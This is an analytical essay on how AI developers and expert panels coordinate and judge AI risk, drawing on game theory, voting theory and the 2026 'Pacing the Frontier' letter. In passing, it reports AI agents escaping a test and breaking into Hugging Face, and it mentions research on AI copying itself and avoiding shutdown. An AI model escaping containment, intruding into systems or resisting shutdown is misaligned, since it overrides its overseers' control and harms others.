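Matters get worse if Alder does not know what Birch thinks. A rival that denies the danger behaves much like the firm in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational, and they distinguish three levels. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate trust, the firms stop at once in one equilibrium and race to disaster in another. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

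The comparison is not exact, because a sceptic, unlike a firm that never stops, might be persuaded by evidence. But it still means that two rival developers can both race because each suspects the other of not taking the danger seriously.

Promises and monitoring don't solve this problem, because Birch can believe everything Alder says and still prefer to race. Birch would prefer pacing only if it raised its estimate of the hazard to at least 0.5, perhaps after a convincing test of dangerous capabilities, or if it faced a large enough penalty. At an estimate of 0.4, a penalty of just over 4% of the value of racing would be enough. If Birch thought there was no danger, the penalty would have to exceed 20%.

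## How much agreement cooperation needs

Alder and Birch failed to pace because they disagreed about the danger. They might still agree on a less demanding measure for different reasons, without either changing its estimate of the danger. Alder could support outside testing of new models because it fears losing control of them, while Birch could support the same tests because they would reassure its customers.

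Voluntary cooperation may need less agreement than it first appears to. The parties have to accept the same measure, but they can have different reasons for doing so. Each also has to know that the others accept it, because a developer has little reason to hold back if it expects to be the only one. A law can bind companies that disagree with it, but enough legislators have to agree to pass it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

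Judges on the same court often reach the same verdict despite holding different philosophies. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Cass Sunstein (1994) called this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept an outcome and a modest reason for it without settling the general principle behind it. In one of his examples, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because one believes that people have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

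According to Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people usually reach such an agreement by moving from the abstraction that divides them to something more particular. The US Sentencing Commission did this when its seven members wrote guidelines for judges. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had the evidence to work that out in detail. The commission settled on a rule based mainly on typical past sentences. Sunstein warns that agreement doesn't make a rule good, and that this one may have carried over the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges.

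Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea of incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They want to reconcile researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, with those who worry about much more capable future systems. They recommend such an agreement when a disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Their candidates for agreement include rules for military AI, measures against AI-generated disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One person might support publication norms because criminals could exploit the research now, and another because open development could become dangerous once systems are more advanced.

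The reasoning has four premises:

1. What a measure achieves depends on whether the parties carry it out, and hardly at all on why they do.
2. At least one useful measure is worth its price to every party, judged by that party's own views.
3. The parties will not settle their deeper disagreement soon.
4. Waiting until they do would be costly.

If all four hold, the parties should adopt the measure now and leave the deeper disagreement open.

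The claim that the disagreement will last is well supported, since forecasters have stayed far apart on the chance of an AI catastrophe even after months of exchanging arguments. The harm of waiting is harder to establish without taking sides. Stix and Maas admit that they assume AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. They add that a hasty agreement on one policy could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer another. Whether a measure is worth its drawbacks to everyone also depends on the measure. For example, Birch might accept a test that delays a release by a week but refuse one that delays it by a year.

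### When someone has to interpret the measure

The claim that reasons hardly matter is the weakest of the four. Suppose a legislature requires developers to test new models for "serious harm" before release. Groups that worry about discrimination and groups that worry about biological weapons can both support the law. The testing agency then gets enough money for 20 tests and has to choose which ones to run. Each group wants tests for the harms it worries about, so they resume the argument they had put aside, and an official settles it.

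American legislators have often made agreements of this kind. Sunstein observes that they could create large regulatory agencies only by settling on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving people outside the deal to decide what those words meant. Such agreements can last for years, as Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes, but they can also hide wide disagreement about particular cases.

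Stix and Maas regard agreement on a vague principle, such as a duty to develop AI responsibly, as the worst outcome, because the two sides stop discussing what divides them and get no policy in return. They recommend agreeing only on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

A list of named tests answers the objection well because it leaves little to interpret when the law takes effect, but it makes agreement harder to reach. The groups have to write the list together, which brings back part of the argument they hoped to avoid, and some may leave the negotiations. The list will also go out of date when a model has an ability that nobody thought to test. The parties can prepare by agreeing on who will revise the list and how often. They don't need common reasons for this either, although they will probably argue about who gets the job.

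### Advocates with different aims

People who worry about present harms and people who worry about catastrophe disagree mostly about reasons and priorities, so an incompletely theorized agreement, which doesn't require shared reasons, suits them. Some have reached one in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which favours keeping humans in charge of AI. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign about catastrophic risks, also support it. Endorsing a statement takes little effort, so the declaration shows that these groups will appear together in public, but not that they would share money or give up a favourite demand. Cooperation has lasted longer on military AI, where Stix and Maas point to years of joint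 work by activists and lawyers with both kinds of concern.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Within days Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on a paper about the harms of language models published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but thought its talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. The two sides supported some of the same measures and disagreed mainly about the reasons for them, which the letter had set out at length. A shorter letter might have avoided the dispute, though the two sides also had different priorities for regulation.

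Stix and Maas use three older cases to argue that unity matters. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete policy goals, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. In 1975, biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar to set shared standards, and their openness helped inform the political debate about genetic technology. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to engage politicians in responsible development. These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it, because the missile treaty also required two governments that wanted it.

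Advocates of a halt and advocates of safety standards have a different problem, because they want different measures. The most they can share is a step that both need, such as a reliable way to check what developers are training. Sunstein argues that when an agreement leaves out the deeper principle, the side that wanted more loses one decision but keeps its convictions. An advocate of a halt who accepts standards today has therefore not conceded that standards are enough.

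Advocates who want a halt to AI development can support safety standards alongside those who want only standards, but this cooperation may not help both groups. If standards satisfy politicians and the public, a halt may become less likely, which works against the advocates who want one. If standards build the skills and institutions that a halt would require, they help both groups. Advocates who agree completely about the danger can disagree about which of these will happen, and evidence about how politicians respond to partial measures would do more to settle that disagreement than further debate about the risk.

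### Not knowing that others agree

People who agree may still fail to act because each of them thinks the others disagree. In 1974 Jerry Harvey, a management expert, called this the Abilene paradox, after a family in Texas who drove 50 miles through the heat to eat a bad dinner in Abilene. When they got home, they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the trip because he thought the others might be bored, and they had gone along to please everyone else.

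Developers would be in a similar position if each raced only because it thought the others were determined to. The AI researcher David Krueger gave a partly similar explanation when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that those involved generally do not believe it is possible to stop, and called that "the mistake" (openparliament.ca). He also named other motives, including a desire for money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity.

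Those other motives limit the comparison. One honest conversation would have kept the family at home, because nobody stood to gain from the trip. But a developer may gain a great deal by racing while its rivals slow down, which would give it a reason to exaggerate its willingness to stop. Talk can solve an Abilene paradox and may help in an assurance game, but it doesn't change the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma.

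Even accurate knowledge of what a rival wants may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose Alder and Birch would each hold back if the other did, and a journalist privately tells each that the other is willing. Alder still doesn't know whether Birch has heard the same about Alder. If Birch hasn't, it will expect Alder to race and will race as well, so Alder had better race too. The journalist could tell Alder that Birch has been informed, but then Birch would not know that Alder knew this, and so on.

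Common knowledge removes this doubt. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create it in one step, because everyone hears the news and sees the others hear it. Where racing and pacing are both stable, common knowledge that every firm would rather pace could help the firms move from racing to pacing. Alder would still not know what Birch was doing in private.

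### Joining when enough others have joined

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in which people decide whether to join something such as a riot or a strike based on how many others already have. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will, so someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone.

Suppose five developers are deciding whether to adopt a costly safety measure, and each has a threshold, the number of others that must adopt it first. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first developer adopts the measure without waiting, the second follows the first, the third follows those two, and so on until all five have adopted it. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first adopts the measure, because none of the others will follow a single developer.

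| Thresholds | How they decide | Number that join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | One at a time | 5 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | One at a time | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | The second and third join together | 5 |

The average threshold has risen only from 2 to 2.2, so this group is almost the same as the one in which everybody joined. Yet an observer who saw one developer join and four refuse might conclude that the industry was hostile to the measure. Granovetter made this point about crowds, arguing that their behaviour can be a poor guide to what their members want.

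The last row of the table shows how a deal between two developers can bring in all five. If the second and third developers join at the same time, each has two others with it, the first developer and its partner in the deal. The fourth then joins because three others have, and the fifth joins because four have. This works as long as the two making the deal know each other's thresholds, which is a practical reason for companies to say publicly how many others they would need, and which ones.

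Real developers care about which rivals join as well as how many. A company may ignore ten small firms and wait for its closest competitor. The model also assumes that everyone can see who has joined and that nobody drops out. Someone also has to go first. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. If that pressure is enough to stop all of them, nobody has a threshold of 0, and cooperation won't start without outside intervention. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model suggests that at least one company would take a limited step by itself, though its threshold for a long pause could be much higher.

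### What the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording, Axios reported.

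The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI systems. The signatories asked for a way to slow down but did not call on anyone to slow down yet.

A letter by AI staff had 1,134 signatories on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Fortune (2026) put the count above 1,200 a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison put it at 1,324 by 2 August. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the letter's website from launch day, lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which together account for all but 18 of the names.

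The employees who signed the open letter were a small part of the labs' workforce. Andrew Trask used rough staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The blogger thezvi cites these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

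Seventy of the first 1,134 signatories added a public comment, and they disagreed a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought survival depended on slowing the race. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and feared that a careless attempt would do more harm than good. Dawn Song of Meta called it a heavy-handed measure the world might never need. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not consider the current pace dangerous, and Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many pause proposals would concentrate power in a few hands.

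They could all sign because each thought it was better to prepare a mechanism now than to invent one in a crisis. This is an incompletely theorized agreement on a next step. According to thezvi, the drafters made the agreement possible by separating preparation from action, choosing the word "pacing" over "pause", and not specifying how severe the danger might be.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* agreed on much less about pacing itself. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted far more clarity about what the ability to pace would mean. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was not sure that automated research was the right target. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean directing more research and development towards safety, not doing less of it. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic thought the US government had a crucial role in running the effort, while an anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort with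 no ties to any single country. Developers had also split shortly before over models that anyone can download, when Anthropic did not sign an open letter on the subject. The signatories did not say whether pacing would apply to such models. A government that built the tools would have to settle these questions, and could lose supporters with each decision.

The letter also divided people outside the companies. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, accused the drafters of playing down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make readers think of recent security failures, while signatories had in mind machines that replace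 humanity. According to thezvi, the ambiguity was deliberate and justified, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. He endorses the letter's request but would have been more explicit about the threat to human survival.

### How much of the agreement became public

Some people signed to create common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also want to slow down.

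The letter partly achieved that. Every developer now knows that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao want the option of slowing down, and each knows that the others know it. However, almost a quarter of the first signatories were anonymous, so they add to the total but their colleagues can't tell who they are. Some people may also have signed because they thought their colleagues wanted them to, as in the Abilene paradox. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI described his endorsement as conflicted. But people could sign anonymously or not sign at all, which makes this a less likely explanation for most of the names.

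Most of the letter's signatories cannot decide what their employers do. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter as companies, but Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet replied. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the conditions under which it would slow down.

Individual employees came closer to stating a threshold. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote that slowing down is impossible unless everyone does it. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors carried on. If their employers' thresholds differ this much, a public agreement that pacing may be necessary will not by itself lead anyone to slow down.

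Six weeks after signing, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

### Four statements compared

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a reference page, contrasts two statements from 2023. Leading researchers signed the pause letter, but hardly anyone who ran an AI company did, except Elon Musk. Industry leaders as well as researchers signed the Statement on AI Risk, which warned of extinction but did not call for any restrictions.

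| Statement | What it requested | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | Researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk | No leading developer announced such a pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority | Researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Nothing that anyone can trace to it with confidence, since it named no action |
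| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | Researchers and public figures, but not the heads of the leading developers | Sanders and Casar have introduced a bill with a similar aim |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Amodei | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and in September the heads of rival companies agreed that development should slow down |

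The industry's leaders signed when a statement required nothing of their companies in the near future, and almost none of them signed when it required a stop. Four statements are too few to establish a rule, and the technology changed a lot between the first and the last. But the pattern is consistent with vague or distant requests being easier to sign, and it means that a long list of industry names is weak evidence that the signers are willing to give something up. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

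It is also hard to say how much *Pacing the Frontier* contributed to the September agreement. The break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the same people a week before the letter appeared, and it could explain both the signatures and the later change of tone. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt viscerally. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, a bigger step than any company has attributed to the letter.

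## When a group judges better than its members

A group can agree on a measure and still be wrong about it. A developer or government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may ask a committee, hoping that several people will judge better than one. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which a group does judge better, and a committee on AI risk may not meet them.

### The jury theorem

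In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, compared a majority vote with the judgement of a single voter. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows, and approaches 100%. (The theorem covers groups with an odd number of members, which cannot tie.)

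If three evaluators vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be wrong. These add up to 0.648.

In general, the chance of being right is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) higher for three voters than for one. This difference is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so voters who are usually wrong do worse together than alone.

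| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, all using one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 60.8% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 60% |

In the last column, all the evaluators read the same test report. The report is sound 60% of the time, and each evaluator then has a 90% chance of being right. The rest of the time it is misleading, and each has only a 15% chance. Each evaluator is still right 60% of the time overall, but they now tend to make their mistakes together. A group of eleven is therefore hardly better than one evaluator, and a group of a thousand would still be right only about 60% of the time, when the report is sound.

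*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence, concepts and methods, so a secret ballot doesn't prevent shared errors. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups do better, but even a huge group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If a large committee relying on one report is right 60% of the time, the majority view of three such committees, each with an independent report of the same quality, would be right about 65% of the time. A new report therefore helps more than extra readers of the old one.

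It is also hard to know whether the voters do better than chance. People may be right about most questions and still usually be wrong about one kind, such as questions where the available evidence is misleading. Nobody has a track record of judging AI catastrophes that would show whether questions about them are of that kind.

Adding weaker voters can also make a group worse. If three evaluators vote independently, and one is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, their majority is right 74.4% of the time, so the group would do better to let the first decide. If both answers are also equally likely beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The first evaluator's vote then gets a weight of 1.39 and the others 0.41 each, so the first outvotes them both. But a committee can only use such weights if it knows how accurate its members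 are, and a proxy such as a university degree may be a poor guide to accuracy.

### Voting against one's own evidence

Condorcet assumed that people vote for the answer they believe is correct, but someone who wants the group to get the right answer can have a reason to vote for a different one.

Suppose a model's release needs the approval of all eleven evaluators on a panel. Each has run a private test that gives the right result 70% of the time. Before testing, the model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evaluators consider it equally bad to release a dangerous model or block a safe one. An evaluator whose test indicates danger knows that her vote matters only if the other ten approve. In that case, most of their tests probably indicated safety and hers was probably wrong, so she has a reason to approve.

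The evaluators can't all reason this way every time, because she could then learn nothing from their approvals. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses juries whose members vote strategically. For the eleven evaluators, the same kind of analysis gives an equilibrium in which an evaluator with a bad test result approves about 81% of the time.

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
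|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8% | 8% |
| Unanimity, if everyone votes honestly | Almost none | 98% |
| Unanimity, if everyone votes strategically | 21% | 48% |

When evaluators vote strategically, requiring unanimity to release a model lets through more dangerous models and blocks more safe ones than a majority vote does. Under unanimity, a larger panel can also release more dangerous models. Three strategic evaluators would release 14% of them, compared with 21% for eleven. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same for juries, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can increase with the size of the jury. Under majority rule with eleven evaluators, one evaluator's vote matters only when the other ten split evenly, so in this example she can safely follow her own test.

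People do sometimes vote this way. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six made decisions like a jury's. Under the unanimity rule, many members voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well.

The evaluators could avoid the problem by showing one another their test results before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, by Peter Coughlan, argues for unanimity when jurors can communicate and disagreement leads to a mistrial. But sharing results works only if people report them truthfully, which is much less likely when they want different outcomes.

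### Voters with opposed interests

When developers vote for their own interests, the result reflects how much power each side has, not whether a rule would improve safety. Suppose seven developers vote on a rule that would make safety tests compulsory for very large models. Four build only small models and would gain an advantage from the rule, while the other three build large models and would lose by it. If each votes for its own interest, the rule passes four to three whether or not the tests work. If one of the large-model developers split into three companies with a vote each, the rule would fail five to four.

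If voters know their own interests and vote for them, a majority vote can still find the option that benefits most of them. But that option may do more harm than good overall. If the rule benefits each small developer by 1 and harms each large one by 10, it passes with a net loss of 26. The calculation also leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk from AI and has no vote.

Developers have interests at stake, but they know a great deal about their own systems, so their votes have some value as evidence. A vote against a developer's own interest is stronger evidence than a vote that serves it. Support from one of the three large developers would be some reason to think the tests worked.

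### Averaging estimates

The English scientist Francis Galton studied a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a cattle fair in 1906. The median guess, the middle one when all the guesses are put in order, was within 0.8% of the true weight.

Combining guesses helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose three evaluators estimate how many days a skilled attacker will need to get past a model's safeguards. They guess 10, 20 and 60, and the true answer is 24. Their errors are 14, 4 and 36 days, but the average of their guesses is 30, which is off by only 6. When one squares the errors, an exact rule connects these numbers:

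Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance measures how far apart the guesses are. Here the average squared error is about 503 and the variance about 467, which leaves 36, the square of 6. By this measure, the average guess is never worse than the members are on average. It can be worse than the best member's guess, as it was here, where the evaluator who guessed 20 was closer.

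If the guesses had been 50, 60 and 70, all of them too high, the average would have been 60, no better than the middle evaluator's guess. A committee gains from diversity when its members make different mistakes. Adding someone who guesses wildly increases the variance, but also the average error.

Even moderate overlap between people's errors limits how accurate a crowd can be. Suppose the members are equally accurate and each one's errors average out to zero over many questions, but any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no connection and 1 means identical errors. Then the average judgment of a crowd, however large, is no more accurate than that of four such people with independent errors.

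### What discussion changes

People who compare answers lose some of their independence, but they may also learn something. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the loss of independence by having 144 students answer factual questions and then revise their answers several times. Some saw none of the others' estimates, while others saw either the average or every estimate. Students who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become much more accurate.

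Social influence is most dangerous when the crowd is already biased. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people shift towards the most common answers, so the estimates cluster around the biased value. The group then seems to agree, although its estimate may be far from the truth.

The students in Zurich saw numbers but could not discuss them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that allowed discussion. At a public event, 5,180 people answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

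The comparison of group and individual answers used the 280 groups with valid data from all five members. The average of just four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers from those groups. A second chance to think did not explain the improvement, because on questions people had not discussed, the averages of their second answers were less than 3% better. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 100 people, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

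Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Navajas and colleagues therefore reduced the error further, by 26% on average, when they took each person from a different group instead of taking whole groups. With five people from five separate groups, the average of their second answers was more accurate than the average first answer of the whole auditorium.

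These results suggest having several small panels discuss a model separately and then combining their estimates. However, the questions at the event had known answers and the participants had no reason to mislead one another. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022), a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, also found that the effect of social influence depends on how far it is concentrated in a few people and on how the initial estimates are spread.

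The growing difference between groups is related to polarisation, the tendency of a group to end up with a more extreme view than its members' average view before they talked. Polarisation does less harm when someone combines many groups' answers than when one group decides alone. A developer's staff and a group of advocates may each become surer of their own view by talking mostly among themselves.

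A group can also suppress doubts that its members already have. In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used the word groupthink for cases where members of a close-knit group value agreement more than a realistic assessment of their options. One of his main examples was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved although some had private doubts. Unlike the family in the Abilene paradox, who hid a preference, these advisers held back information that might have changed the decision. Janis recommended that leaders keep their own view to themselves at first and that separate groups work on the same question. He drew his theory from a few famous decisions, so it doesn't establish how often groups fail this way.

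### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

Even a panel that votes honestly on sound evidence can contradict itself. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chen must decide whether to release a model. They agree that release is justified only if the tests were thorough and the safeguards work.

| | Were the tests thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
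| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions, but a majority opposes release, a result known as the doctrinal paradox. The panel releases the model if it votes on the conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on release. Ben and Chen agree on what to do for different reasons, which is enough for an incompletely theorized agreement but leaves the panel with no reason for blocking the model that a majority accepts.

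The two procedures present a trade-off. Suppose each member judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently. If both conditions are met, voting on the conditions releases the model 61% of the time, and voting on release does so 49% of the time. If only one condition is met, voting on the conditions wrongly releases the model 17% of the time, and voting on release does so 11% of the time. A panel that fears a dangerous release much more than a delay should therefore vote on release directly. The answer could change if members judged the conditions better than the overall decision, for example because each condition matched someone's expertise.

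A panel may also have to justify its decision, as a court does, and voting on the conditions gives it reasons it can publish. The panel should choose its procedure before anyone votes, because a chair who knew how Ada, Ben and Chen would answer could otherwise decide the outcome by choosing what they voted on.

### Two groups that could not persuade each other

Forecasters have used both averaging and discussion to estimate the risk from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament between specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed their views for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

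The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, and reported the findings in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement, which has long taken an interest in such risks.

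Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants in the collaboration read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Question | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
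| The same question at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| By 2100, AI that surpasses people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. They had understood those arguments, since each group could summarise the other's position well. The two groups largely agreed that very capable AI is coming. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

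Some of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces disputes about existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect.

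The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a result that sceptics thought very unlikely could still change their minds a great deal. Otherwise the two groups mostly cared about different evidence. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

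Averaging the final forecasts doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on the averaging method and on whom the organisers invite. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%. If 20 of the 22 participants had been sceptics with the median sceptic's view, the ordinary average would have been about 2%. The researchers chose equal groups to study disagreement, so there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is right.

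Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That makes sense if the peers have evidence of their own. If the peers rely on the same reading and on one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, as with the evaluators who all used one report.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have changed more minds. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the researchers said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists can often run an experiment that bears directly on their dispute, while forecasters who disagree about the year 2100 have to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers are also trying AI as an aid to these collaborations, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did in *AI assists adversarial collaboration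 in debate on minority salience*.

### What an expert panel can get wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. This shows how their opinions change and lets the organisers compare forecasts with events.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if discussion brought all the experts to the same view, much of the uncertainty would remain.

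In spring 2026, the panel forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that this had happened. Assuming that it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The two groups were close on this question, unlike the groups in the adversarial collaboration on the chance of catastrophe.

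Such questions are easy to misread. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. An expert who answers "30%" for rapid progress is predicting that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", not that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The Institute corrected its presentation of the results after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

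Recent benchmark results also suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A median limits the effect of a few wild answers, but if 60% of the experts guess too low, the median will be too low as well, and recruiting more experts who think the same way won't help.

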